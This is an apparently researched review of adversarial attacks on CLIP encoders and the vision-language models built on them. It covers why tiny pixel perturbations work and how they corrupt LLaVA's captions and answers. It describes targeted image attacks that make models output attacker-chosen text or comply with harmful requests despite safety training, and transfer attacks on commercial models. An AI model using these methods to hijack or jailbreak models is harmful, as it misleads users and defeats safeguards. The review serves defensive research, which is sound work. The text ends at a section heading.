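In an adversarial test, an image counts as a mistake if the model mislabels any version of it within the perturbation budget. With a budget of 1/255, each of the 150,528 numbers in an image can take three values, which gives about $10^{71{,}820}$ possible versions. A model could label all but a tiny fraction of them correctly and still be counted wrong on that image.

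Random noise almost never causes those failures. Suppose that every channel matters equally and that moving all of them one step in the harmful direction just cancels the true class's lead. If noise instead moves each channel four steps up or down at random, at least 62.5% of the channels must move in the harmful direction to cancel the lead. The probability of this is the same as that of getting at least 62.5% heads in 150,528 fair coin tosses, which is below 1 in $10^{2000}$.

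A training set of billions of images would almost certainly contain no successful adversarial perturbation, even if every image were a noisy copy of the same photograph. Adding sketches gives the model more images to classify correctly, but it hardly trains the model to keep its answer under the small changes to each image that would fool it. Training can therefore reduce the average error while leaving the worst-case error near 100%.

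The argument explains why diverse training data doesn't necessarily protect CLIP from tiny perturbations, but not why the images that fool it are so close to ordinary ones. That depends on how the encoder maps pixels to embeddings.

### Do the two kinds of robustness go together?

If the argument is right, better data should improve results on natural shifts without reliably helping against attacks. The ViT-B/16 classifiers that Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested fit this prediction, since more pretraining data made them better on ImageNet-R and worse under PGD. But the larger ViT-L/16 improved on both with more data. Training on perturbed images should help against attacks even when the images are less varied, as it did when Croce and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on perturbed images from ImageNet alone.

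Taori and colleagues compared the two kinds of robustness in a much larger collection of 204 ImageNet models. They attacked the models with PGD at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255, and at two budgets that limit the overall size of the change instead of the change to each channel. They then compared the models' effective robustness, which holds clean accuracy fixed, under attack and on ImageNetV2.

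Among the models that had extra data or some kind of robustness training, the correlation was −0.05, or practically none. For noise, blur and other corruptions, it was 0.24. A real relationship would be hard to detect with this test, because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varies. Among the more accurate models, even those that stood out gained only one or two points. However, Taori and colleagues report similar conclusions for the other natural shifts.

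Some of their results do show a connection. One test used short runs of video frames that people see as nearly identical, and scored each model on its worst frame within ten frames of the starting one. Models trained on perturbed images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such dataset and 4.9 on another. This fits the distinction between average and worst case, since the test itself measures the worst case among similar images.

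Those gains did not always make the models more accurate on shifted images. Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted images from adding a robustness technique to a model. For ResNet-50s trained on perturbed images, it averaged −8.5 points on the first video dataset and −0.7 on the second. These models lost less accuracy between the starting frame and the worst one, but they began with lower accuracy.

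ImageNet-R is harder to fit into the argument, because its score is an ordinary average over artworks. One model trained with PGD had an effective robustness of 22.7 points there, but its accuracy was only 5.7 points higher than that of the same model without this training. If the original model scored as its ImageNet accuracy predicted, the other 17 points came from a lower expected score, because adversarial training had reduced accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy on the artworks still rose, perhaps because training on perturbed images makes a network rely less on fine texture, which a painting or embroidery changes completely.

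Adversarial training can sometimes help with natural shifts, but a model that handles natural shifts well will not necessarily resist attacks. Taori and colleagues published their study before CLIP existed, and the evidence for CLIP itself is more limited. Wang and colleagues report that CLIP's average effective robustness under ten attacks is comparable to that of supervised models. That average includes attacks computed on another network, which barely affect CLIP, and strong white-box attacks that reduce nearly every model's accuracy to almost zero. It shows no advantage as large as the one CLIP has on renditions, but it is too crude to rule out a small one.

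A better test would use the models that Nguyen and colleagues trained, which share an architecture but differ widely in effective robustness because of their training data. Measuring the smallest perturbation that fools each model, at equal clean accuracy, would show whether data that helps with sketches also makes attacks harder.

### What recent papers mean by "robustness"

Papers on new versions of CLIP often use "robustness" to mean robustness to natural shifts. *AspectCLIP* (2026), which proposes a change to CLIP's training, reports improved robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. These tests use unmodified images, so they don't measure resistance to PGD.

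The word "adversarial" can mislead in the same way. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) reports a gain of 0.8 points over the strongest competing method on "natural adversarial examples". These are the unmodified photographs in ImageNet-A, which its creators chose because a ResNet-50, a different model from the ones now being tested, misclassified them. Taori and colleagues found that among classifiers more accurate than a ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. An attacker, by contrast, can compute a new perturbation for each new model.

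## What inside the encoder makes small perturbations so effective?

Small perturbations work mainly because an encoder's output depends slightly on almost every pixel, and an attack can make all those slight effects add up. This is true of neural networks generally. Researchers have also proposed two more specific causes: the separation between image and text embeddings in CLIP's shared space, and a few unusually large values inside the network. Both can affect an attack, but there is no good evidence that either makes CLIP's labels easy to change with tiny perturbations.

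### How tiny changes add up

For a small enough perturbation $\delta$, calculus gives an estimate of the new embedding, which Xing and colleagues apply to CLIP:

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J\delta$$

Each entry of the Jacobian $J$ is the rate at which one number in the embedding changes with one channel value of a pixel. For CLIP's ViT-B/32 and a 224-by-224 image, $J$ has 512 rows and 150,528 columns.

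An attacker who wants to change the label has to remove the true class's lead over a rival. If $f$ gives embeddings of length 1 and the two class texts have embeddings $v_y$ and $v_k$, the lead is $f(x)\cdot(v_y-v_k)$. The perturbation changes it by about

$$(v_y-v_k)\cdot J\delta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\delta_i,\qquad g=J^{\top}(v_y-v_k)$$

If each channel can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the most harmful perturbation is $\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, which lowers the lead by $\varepsilon\sum|g_i|$. Random noise that moves each channel up or down by $\varepsilon$ typically raises or lowers the lead by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum g_i^2}$, with an average change of zero. If all $n$ channels matter equally, the attack's effect grows with $n$, while the noise's effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$.

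In the earlier example, one colour step in any channel shifts the lead by 0.00000027, and the perturbation must cancel a lead of 0.04. The table extends this example to other image sizes.

| Image width | Channel values | Change from attack | Typical change from noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 3,072 | 0.0008 | 0.000015 | 55 |
| 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.041 | 0.00010 | 388 |
| 448 pixels | 602,112 | 0.163 | 0.00021 | 776 |

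Real channels don't matter equally. If the sensitivities follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio at 224 pixels drops from 388 to about 310. If only 1% of the channels matter, it drops to 39. Larger images may also have a lower sensitivity per channel, which would shrink the changes from both attacks and noise. So the number of pixels explains why attacks do so much more damage than noise, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack can cancel the lead.

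Noise moves CLIP's embedding, but mostly in directions that don't affect the label. Xing and colleagues treat an image as probably unattacked if random noise of up to 4/255 moves its embedding by at least 20% of its length. A sideways movement of that size rotates the embedding by about 11°, three times the 3.6° needed to cancel a lead of 0.04 in the earlier example. However, a random movement in 512 dimensions typically has only about 4% of its length along any one direction. If the movement is spread evenly across directions, it takes the embedding about 0.009 towards or away from the boundary with the rival class, which is 0.063 away. This fits the ImageNet result, where noise lowered CLIP's accuracy only from 59.7% to 59.3%.

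### Is this only a property of linear models?

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the adding-up argument for linear classifiers and proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A perturbation of a quarter of the pixel range raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, so a model can have this weakness without being deep or trained on web-scale data.

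"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tests whether training on random noise protects a network from attack. A neural network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of images under the single-step FGSM attack. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%, while training on FGSM perturbations reduced it to 17.9% in a larger version of the network. We'd expect this result if random noise hardly ever pushes an image in the harmful direction.

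Later work disputes the claim that networks are almost linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found significant non-linear behaviour even close to an image, and more of it in the direction of an FGSM attack than in random directions. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) adds that linear classifiers don't always have adversarial examples.

These objections limit the estimate's range more than they weaken the adding-up argument, which depends only on the sensitivities at the current image. Iterative attacks such as PGD recalculate these sensitivities after every step, which helps explain why they reduced CLIP's accuracy to zero when a single large FGSM step did not.

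The argument also does not explain why training produces such sensitivities. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* reviews one proposal, that networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that help distinguish categories but that small changes can alter. Researchers have supported this proposal by training working classifiers on only adversarial examples.

The best evidence that sensitivity matters for CLIP comes from adversarial fine-tuning. Xing and colleagues found that it reduces how far random noise moves the embedding of an unaltered image. Adversarial fine-tuning also raises accuracy under pixel attacks, but it changes much else in the network, so the higher accuracy may not come from the lower sensitivity. CLIP's narrow similarity margins also make a given sensitivity more damaging.

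### Why images and texts stay apart

In CLIP's shared space, image embeddings occupy one region and text embeddings another, a separation called the modality gap. A photo and a fitting caption typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, although the contrastive loss is lowest when every image embedding coincides with that of its caption.

The loss depends on differences between similarities, so it hardly penalises the gap. In the batch of three at the start, the dog photo had similarities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.15 to the captions. Adding 0.6 to each would raise them to 0.90, 0.78 and 0.75 but leave the softmax probabilities unchanged.

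Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) trace the modality gap to the state of the encoders before training in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* They randomly initialised CLIP's ViT-B/32 50 times and embedded 5,000 images and texts. The images formed one tight cluster and the texts another, and the two clusters were much farther apart than the points within each.

Training then moves each caption embedding $y_i$ towards its own image $x_i$ and away from a weighted average of all images. In simplified form, the update is proportional to

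$$(x_i-y_i)-\sum_k\frac{Q^x(k,i)+Q^y(k,i)}{2}(x_k-y_i)$$

Here $Q^x(k,i)$ is the probability of choosing caption $i$ for image $k$, and $Q^y(k,i)$ is the probability of choosing image $k$ for caption $i$. Early in training, captions close to the image cluster get more than their share of probability, so the update pushes them away from it, while captions further away move closer. Each cluster therefore flattens along the line between the two clusters.

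Suppose every image now has coordinate $a$ along that line and every caption has $b$. If the weights in the sum add up to 1, the update along the line is $(a-b)-(a-b)=0$. Training still matches images with captions in the other directions, but the gap stays.

The weights did add up to roughly 1 late in the simulations by Chowers and colleagues. These simulations moved the embeddings directly instead of training whole encoders, and the clusters merged under some settings, so contrastive training is likely to produce the gap but may not always do so.

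### Does closing the gap protect CLIP?

Chowers and colleagues prove that closing the gap makes labels more robust to noise in the text embeddings. Take two class texts $t_1$ and $t_2$, and let $y$ be an image's position measured from the midpoint between them. The first class leads by $(t_1-t_2)\cdot y$. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in each text coordinate adds a random term with variance $2\sigma^2\|y\|^2$ to this lead. If the gap is perpendicular to the differences between texts, closing it shortens $y$ without changing the lead, so the noise has less effect.

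For example, with a lead of 0.04 and $\sigma=0.01$, an image's label changes about 0.9% of the time at a distance of 1.2 from the midpoint, and about 0.08% of the time at a distance of 0.9.

To test this, Chowers and colleagues moved the text embeddings towards the average image embedding and added noise to them. As the gap closed, labels became more stable and clean accuracy stayed the same, across several models and on both classification and multiple-choice questions about images. Closing the gap also helped when they stored embeddings at low precision or reworded the answers, but none of their tests perturbed pixels.

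Their method would not help against a pixel attack. It adds the same vector $c$, at right angles to the differences between texts, to every class text. For a perturbed image,

$$f(x+\delta)\cdot(t_1+c)-f(x+\delta)\cdot(t_2+c)=f(x+\delta)\cdot(t_1-t_2)$$

The shift cancels out. Chowers and colleagues use this property to prove that the method preserves clean accuracy, but it holds for every image embedding, including that of an attacked image. Every image keeps its label, right or wrong. (They also offer a looser version that closes more of the gap and can change some labels.)

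The modality gap can't be a necessary cause either. DINO and DINOv2 have no text embeddings and so no such gap, yet they failed almost as completely as CLIP when Croce and colleagues attacked all three on image similarity.

### Where the gap does affect attacks

The shift cancels when a system compares several texts with one image, but it may not cancel when a search engine compares several images with one text or when another network uses the embedding as input.

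*Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) studied the search case, using single images, called CLIPMasterPrints, that each score highly for many captions at once. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues reasoned that if real photographs reach a similarity score of only about 0.3 with their own captions, an unnatural image might score higher. One such image scored at least 0.54 for the titles of ten famous paintings, while the paintings themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33.

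They then built fooling images to match 25 ImageNet classes at once. They also tried to narrow the gap between image and text embeddings as far as they could while keeping most of CLIP's clean accuracy. The table gives the share of real images from those classes that scored lower than the fooling image.

| How they made the fooling image | Original CLIP | Same image, gap partly closed | New image made for the altered CLIP |
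|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from a random image | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Search without the model's weights | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |
| PGD from a natural image, up to 15/255 | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |

Closing the gap made the attack harder, but making images for the altered CLIP recovered about 62% of the lost success with gradient descent, 44% with PGD and 39% with the search that doesn't need the model's weights. These pixel attacks are perceptible, and PGD worked poorly at 10/255 or less, so the experiment doesn't explain why a perturbation of 1/255 is enough to change a label.

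Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, left the gap as it was and varied where the attacked embedding ended up. They perturbed images by up to 32/255 to make CLIP's embedding resemble a chosen text $t$. With $\hat g$ for the direction from the average image embedding to the average text embedding, their attack maximises

$$\cos(f(x+\delta),t)+\lambda\,\hat g\cdot(t-f(x+\delta))$$

The second term rewards an embedding that stays on the image side. The table shows the effect on 350 images. Two captioners each wrote a caption from each embedding, and an attack on a captioner succeeded if the target was among the 10 classes, out of 1,000, that were most similar to its caption.

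| Attack | Captioner trained on COCO | Captioner trained on Conceptual Captions | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the target text only | 44.0% | 55.7% | 100.0% |
| Also staying on the image side | 57.4% | 64.9% | 100.0% |
| Second term with a random direction | 37.1% | 48.6% | 99.7% |

The position along the gap matters for captions but not for classification, as the cancellation above suggests. Captioners may work better with embeddings in the region they were trained on, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a captioner trained on text embeddings also followed the attack more often when the embedding was on the image side (72.0% against 57.4%). On another encoder, ImageBind, staying on the image side gave mixed results for image search.

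### Do attacks exploit unusually large activations?

Many transformers contain a few internal values, or activations, that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer and colleagues suggest that attacks work partly by disturbing these activations. They compared the largest activation in each layer for one image and its attacked version, with a pixel budget of 8/255. In the large OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models, the attack made these activations much smaller. In DeiT III, a supervised transformer, it increased them slightly, mostly in the last few layers.

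Their defense adds ten learned vectors, called robustness tokens, to the transformer's input. They trained these tokens to bring the embeddings of attacked images back towards those of the originals. In DINOv2 the large activations returned to normal, and the large model's accuracy under attack rose from 0.3% to 62.9%. But the attack didn't account for the tokens, so the result doesn't show what an attacker who knew about them could do.

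It also doesn't show that restoring the activations caused the improvement, because the tokens were trained to restore the embeddings. In OpenCLIP, the activations ended up larger than normal, yet the similarity between clean and attacked embeddings rose from 0.13 to 0.91. The smallest DINOv2 model improved from 0.0% to 31.9%, although Pulfer and colleagues say small models don't have these activations. Its original score of 0.0% means a model can fail completely without them.

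Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that large activations protect a network. Their theory concerns neurons that switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold. For inputs $z$, weights $w$ and offset $b$, the distance to the switching point is

$$\frac{|w\cdot z+b|}{\|w\|}$$

If a neuron has weights of (0.6, −0.8) and no offset, the input (1, 1) is 0.2 from its switching point, while the input (100, 1) is 59.2 away. A small perturbation could switch the neuron in the first case but not in the second. The theory covers simple networks without attention or normalisation, both of which CLIP's transformers use.

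In these experiments, large activations and resistance to pixel attacks emerged together during training, in both vision transformers and a convolutional network. Setting the four largest activations of a small transformer to zero reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 39.8% to 21.9%. Removing four random activations reduced it only to 38.8%. Removing the largest activations also lowered clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so it damaged the network generally. None of these experiments used CLIP.

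The two sets of results are compatible if large activations help keep a network stable and a successful attack disrupts them. Researchers could test this on CLIP by fixing the large activations at their average values and computing a new pixel attack on the altered model. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, earlier work on language models found that fixing large activations this way hardly affects performance, whereas setting them to zero seriously harms it. If attacks on CLIP depend on disturbing these activations, fixing them should raise its robust accuracy.

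## How does the weakness pass into vision-language models?

In a vision-language model (VLM), the language model receives an image only as the vision encoder's output, so a perturbation that corrupts this output can also corrupt the answer. LLaVA, a widely studied open VLM, uses CLIP as its encoder. An attacker with LLaVA's weights can ruin most of its captions with changes of 2/255, or make it output a chosen sentence. Replacing CLIP with an encoder trained on perturbed images removes much of this weakness.

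### From pixels to words

LLaVA-1.5-7B has three parts: CLIP's ViT-L/14, a small projection network, and Vicuna-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters.

| Stage | Output for one image | Usual training in LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Resized image | 338,688 channel values | – |
| CLIP encoder | 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers | none (weights stay frozen) |
| Projection | 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers | both stages |
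| Vicuna-7B | text, one token at a time | second stage only |

The encoder divides the 336-by-336-pixel image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and produces a vector for each. LLaVA uses these patch vectors instead of the single embedding that CLIP compares with class texts. The projection converts each patch vector to the length of the vectors that Vicuna uses for text tokens, which are words or parts of words. Vicuna then processes the 576 image tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence.

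An attacker changes only the pixels, but the effect passes through every later stage. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared the projection's output vectors for clean images and for attacked versions of the same images. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.53 with the standard CLIP encoder and about 0.95 with an encoder trained on perturbed images.

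Image tokens also give an attacker more freedom than text tokens do. Each text token must be one of the fixed vectors in Vicuna's vocabulary, whereas an image token can take a continuous range of values. Gradient-based attacks such as PGD can therefore adjust image tokens a little at a time.

### Attacking the encoder or the whole model

An attack on the whole model uses the language model's own training loss. For an image $x$, a prompt $p$ and a text with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the loss is

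$$L(x,p,y)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,p)$$

An untargeted attack raises this loss for a correct caption or answer, and a targeted attack lowers it for the text the attacker wants.

The term $y_{<t}$ means that the model receives the preceding tokens of $y$ when it predicts the next one, even if it would not have produced them itself. If an attack raises the probabilities of a target's three tokens to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the loss is 0.105 + 0.223 + 0.051 = 0.38, and a model that samples its tokens produces the whole target 68% of the time. If the second token had a probability of 0.01, the model would produce the target at most 1% of the time, however likely the other two tokens were.

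An attack on the encoder alone, such as Pulfer and colleagues' attack on SigLIP's features, needs neither the prompt nor the language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that this works on several open VLMs and takes much less computation than attacking the whole model. In one example, the VLM mistakes a military tank for an ambulance. The attack takes less computation because the encoder is much smaller than the language model. LLaVA's encoder has about 300 million parameters, and its language model has more than twenty times as many.

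Such an attack can degrade many different answers at once, but an attacker can more easily make the model produce specific words by using the whole model's loss, because that loss measures how likely those words are.

### How far LLaVA falls

Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on two captioning datasets and four datasets of questions about images, using 500 images from each. They scored captions with CIDEr, which rewards phrases shared with human-written captions and gives more weight to rare phrases. CIDEr scores can exceed 100.

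The single attack ran AutoAttack's self-adjusting version of PGD for 100 steps against one correct caption or answer. At 8/255, the average caption score fell from 100.3 to 5.1, and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 12.5%. A stronger "ensemble" attack used several correct texts in turn, then attacked the remaining images again at higher numerical precision. It reduced the caption score to 1.1 and accuracy to 0%.

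The 12.5% that survived the single attack was therefore not real robustness. A question can have several accepted answers. If people answered "couch" and "sofa", an attack that makes only "couch" less likely may leave the model answering "sofa", which still earns credit.

Much smaller changes have nearly the same effect. The ensemble attack at 2/255 reduced the COCO caption score from 126.5 to 5.8 on a version of LLaVA in which Malik and colleagues trained all of the language model's weights. Average accuracy on three of the question datasets fell from 57.8% to 1.5%.

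### Replacing the encoder

Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with several encoders and attacked each version at 8/255 to find out how much of the weakness depends on the encoder. The FARE encoder is a CLIP encoder that Schlarmann and colleagues briefly trained further on perturbed ImageNet images. The last encoder in the table has the same architecture as CLIP's ViT-L/14, but its large-scale pretraining with captions used perturbed images throughout.

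| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Single attack | Ensemble | Questions, clean | Single attack | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 trained on perturbed ImageNet images | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 19.1% | 10.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Adversarially pretrained ViT-L/14 | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |

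All four versions started from the same language model, Vicuna, and had the same LLaVA training, which used no perturbed images. Under the ensemble attack, the last version kept 43% of its clean caption score, compared with 1% for the version with standard CLIP. If the weakness lay mainly in Vicuna, changing the encoder should have made much less difference.

Malik and colleagues retrained the projection and adapted the language model for each encoder, so these parts also differed somewhat between versions. Schlarmann and colleagues avoided this by replacing the encoder's weights in a finished LLaVA and changing nothing else. Under attack at 4/255, replacing CLIP with FARE raised LLaVA's COCO caption score from 3.1 to 40.9 and its accuracy on the VQAv2 question dataset from 0.0% to 30.5%. The same replacement raised the caption score from 1.1 to 22.8 in OpenFlamingo, which has a different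 language model and connects it to the encoder differently.

Trying each attack on the other versions provides more evidence. The next table shows COCO caption scores at 8/255 for attacks that Malik and colleagues computed on the whole VLM. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G are two larger encoders that were adversarially pretrained and then trained on perturbed ImageNet images.

| Encoder in the VLM used to compute the attack | Tested with CLIP | Tested with FARE | Tested with AdvXL-H | Tested with AdvXL-G |
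|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.3 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | **2.0** | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | **19.1** | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | **44.1** | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | **46.6** |

An attack that ruins LLaVA's captions when it uses CLIP has almost no effect when the VLM uses one of the other encoders, even though the language model started from the same weights. Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks computed on OpenFlamingo also worked on LLaVA when both used CLIP, reducing LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. The perturbations mostly exploit the encoder, although the attacker computed them through the whole model.

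The type of training matters, as does the use of perturbed images. The ViT-B/16 in the encoder comparison was trained only to classify ImageNet images, and LLaVA produced poor captions with it even without an attack. It is also a smaller network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training.

### Why couldn't the language model learn to cope?

Another option is to keep CLIP and train the rest of the VLM to answer correctly despite corrupted image tokens. Malik and colleagues tried this in LLaVA's second training stage. They froze the encoder and trained the projection and language model on images perturbed with three PGD steps at 4/255.

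The result was worse on both clean and attacked images. On clean images, the caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the single attack at 8/255, the caption score fell from 5.1 to 1.8. Under the ensemble attack, no dataset's score exceeded 1.3, and Malik and colleagues report both averages as zero. Perturbing images in both training stages did not solve the problem either.

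An extreme case helps explain the failure. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photo of a dog until the frozen encoder's output is the same as for a clean photo of a bus. The language model then gets the same input in both cases, so no amount of training can make it write "dog" for one and "bus" for the other. Real attacks on CLIP usually leave some similarity to the clean features. But if the image tokens are often misleading during training, the language model can lower its loss by relying less on them and more on what captions usually say. That would also worsen its captions of clean images, as happened here.

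*Double Visual Defense* reports, without giving scores, that the same kind of training on ordinary CLIP produced "a completely crashed model". The paper's usual recipe still trains the encoder, at a twentieth of the normal learning rate, so freezing the encoder may not fully explain the failure.

When Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA the adversarially pretrained ViT-L/14 as its encoder and repeated the training, the caption score under the ensemble attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5, and accuracy on questions rose from 25.9% to 30.2%. The clean scores fell by 4.0 and 2.5 points, respectively. The language model and projection can therefore add some robustness, but far less than changing the encoder did.

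### Does a second encoder help?

Some VLMs combine several encoders to capture more detail. Malik and colleagues found that when an attacker perturbs an image that goes through all of them, the model's robustness depends largely on the weakest encoder. The table shows COCO caption scores under the single attack.

| Encoders | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 20.6 | 8.4 |
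| FARE | 117.9 | 69.6 | 46.7 |
| AdvXL-G | 110.4 | 102.4 | 75.6 |
| AdvXL-G and CLIP | 125.9 | 26.3 | 10.9 |
| AdvXL-G and FARE | 116.8 | 72.4 | 49.3 |
| AdvXL-G and AdvXL-H | 108.9 | 102.2 | 77.1 |

Adding CLIP to AdvXL-G raises the clean score by 15.5 points but lowers the score under an 8/255 attack from 75.6 to 10.9. The pair's clean score is almost the same as CLIP's alone, so the language model probably learned to rely mainly on CLIP's more informative tokens. The AdvXL-G tokens still describe the attacked image fairly well, but ordinary training doesn't teach the language model to favor them when the two encoders' tokens conflict.

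### Making the model output a chosen sentence

In 2023, Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein showed that imperceptible changes to an image could make a VLM output the exact text an attacker chose. An attacker could post such an image online, and the victims would be ordinary users who ask a VLM about it.

Schlarmann and colleagues later tested targeted attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using six target texts and 25 images for each. The texts included a false warning about financial markets and an instruction to visit a web address. The attack succeeded in all 150 cases at 2/255 with the standard CLIP encoder, but in none with FARE, even at 4/255.

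These attacks took 10,000 steps, and Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks with only 500 steps were much less successful. Attack length may also explain why two studies disagree about FARE at 8/255. Malik and colleagues report that targeted attacks with 10,000 steps again largely succeeded, whereas *Double Visual Defense* reports that almost none succeeded with 5,000. The two studies also used different versions of FARE, because Malik and colleagues had retrained it for larger images.

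*Double Visual Defense* measured an attack success rate of 65% against LLaVA with FARE at 16/255, a budget at which changes are often visible. The rate was 3.3% for the paper's own most robust model, which had adversarial training in both pretraining and instruction tuning. A robust encoder therefore means an attacker needs larger changes, but it doesn't rule out control of the output.

### Effects on safety training

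Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that adversarial images could make VLMs comply with such requests, and argued that these attacks were easier through images than through text. These early attacks used larger perturbations than the attacks on captions. The attacker changes an image so that the model is more likely to produce harmful text, then combines the image with harmful requests.

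The encoder matters here too. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful prompts together with an adversarial image and counted the harmful answers.

| Perturbation budget | Standard CLIP | FARE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| 16/255 | 24 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| 32/255 | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| 64/255 | 36 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

LLaVA complied with about a third of the requests without any attack, so its safety training was already weak. FARE didn't improve that, but it limited the harm the adversarial image added. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

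Malik and colleagues used about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text and a classifier to count toxic answers. At 16/255, LLaVA gave 573 toxic answers with standard CLIP, 274 with FARE and 217 with the adversarially pretrained ViT-L/14. At 128/255, the counts were 541, 626 and 271. FARE lost its advantage over CLIP, while the adversarially pretrained encoder kept most of its advantage.

These counts probably understate what an attacker could do. With CLIP, the number of toxic answers fell from 573 at 16/255 to 503 at 64/255, even though the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does. A perfect attack would do at least as well with the larger budget, so this one must have missed more effective images.

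### Newer models and the role of the language model

LLaVA keeps its encoder frozen, but many newer VLMs, including the Qwen-VL and InternVL families, train the encoder along with the language model. This could make the encoder more or less fragile. A 2026 study of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, argues that robustness depends mainly on the language model.

Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, tried to make the vision-language model caption 200 COCO images as "A coconut." They ran 500 attack steps against the encoder and 500 against the whole model, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The attack on the encoder met their threshold for success on 47 images, and the model mentioned a coconut for 38 of those 47. They called the other 153 images resistant.

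Arokiaraj and colleagues then estimated how highly "coconut" ranked among the model's 152,064 possible tokens at different points inside the network. Where the image features enter the language model, the attack raised the word's rank by 5,724 places for the 38 susceptible images and by 3,619 for a sample of 50 resistant ones. At the last layer, the word still ranked 3,754 places higher than without the attack for the susceptible images, but 1,580 places lower for the resistant ones. They conclude that the attack corrupts the encoder to a similar extent for every image and that the language model determines whether the attack succeeds.

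The evidence for this is weak. The improvement at the language model's input was 58% larger for susceptible images, which is not obviously "comparable". By definition, the groups also differed in how well the attack on the encoder had worked.

Another of their measurements looks like an error. After the word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 images, both with and without an attack. Different images should give at least slightly different ranks, so the calculation may not have used the image at all. The rank also conflicts with the report that the attack brought the average loss for the three target tokens close to zero. A token ranked 3,488th has a probability of at most 1/3,488, so its loss is at least 8.16 and the average is at least 2.7.

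The attack may have been too weak, since 500 steps were also much less successful than 10,000 against LLaVA. Still, corrupting an answer is easier than choosing its words. *VisInject* (2026) tested perturbations designed to work across many prompts. According to a language-model judge, they substantially disrupted 79% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's responses but rarely inserted the attacker's text. BLIP-2, an older VLM, was unaffected. *VisInject* attributes this to the small set of learned query tokens through which BLIP-2 passes image features. But gradients can also pass through that component, so an attack computed on BLIP-2 itself might succeed.

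More recent models are also sensitive to tiny changes, at least internally. *Mind the Spike* (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models to switch their unusually large activations on or off. The attack succeeded in at least 90% of attempts on seven of eight models, mostly with changes of 1/255. Accuracy on open-ended questions fell only slightly, from 73.9% to 70.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, so disturbing large activations isn't enough by itself to change most answers. This drop doesn't measure the models' robustness, because the attack didn't aim for wrong answers.

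Apparently no one has published a test of these newer models against the ensemble attack that reduced LLaVA's accuracy to zero, but they are still vulnerable to adversarial images. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on two CLIP encoders and DINOv2, then tested them on six open VLMs, including Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. Without using any of the six models' weights, a standard 300-step attack made them describe a different image, chosen by the attacker, in about 62% of cases.

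## Can an attacker succeed without access to the model?

An attacker who can't get a model's weights can often compute the perturbation on public encoders and use it against that model. Such attacks have made GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash describe an image of the attacker's choice. They need larger changes than white-box attacks, typically 12/255 or 16/255, and give the attacker less control over the answer.

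### Why perturbations carry over

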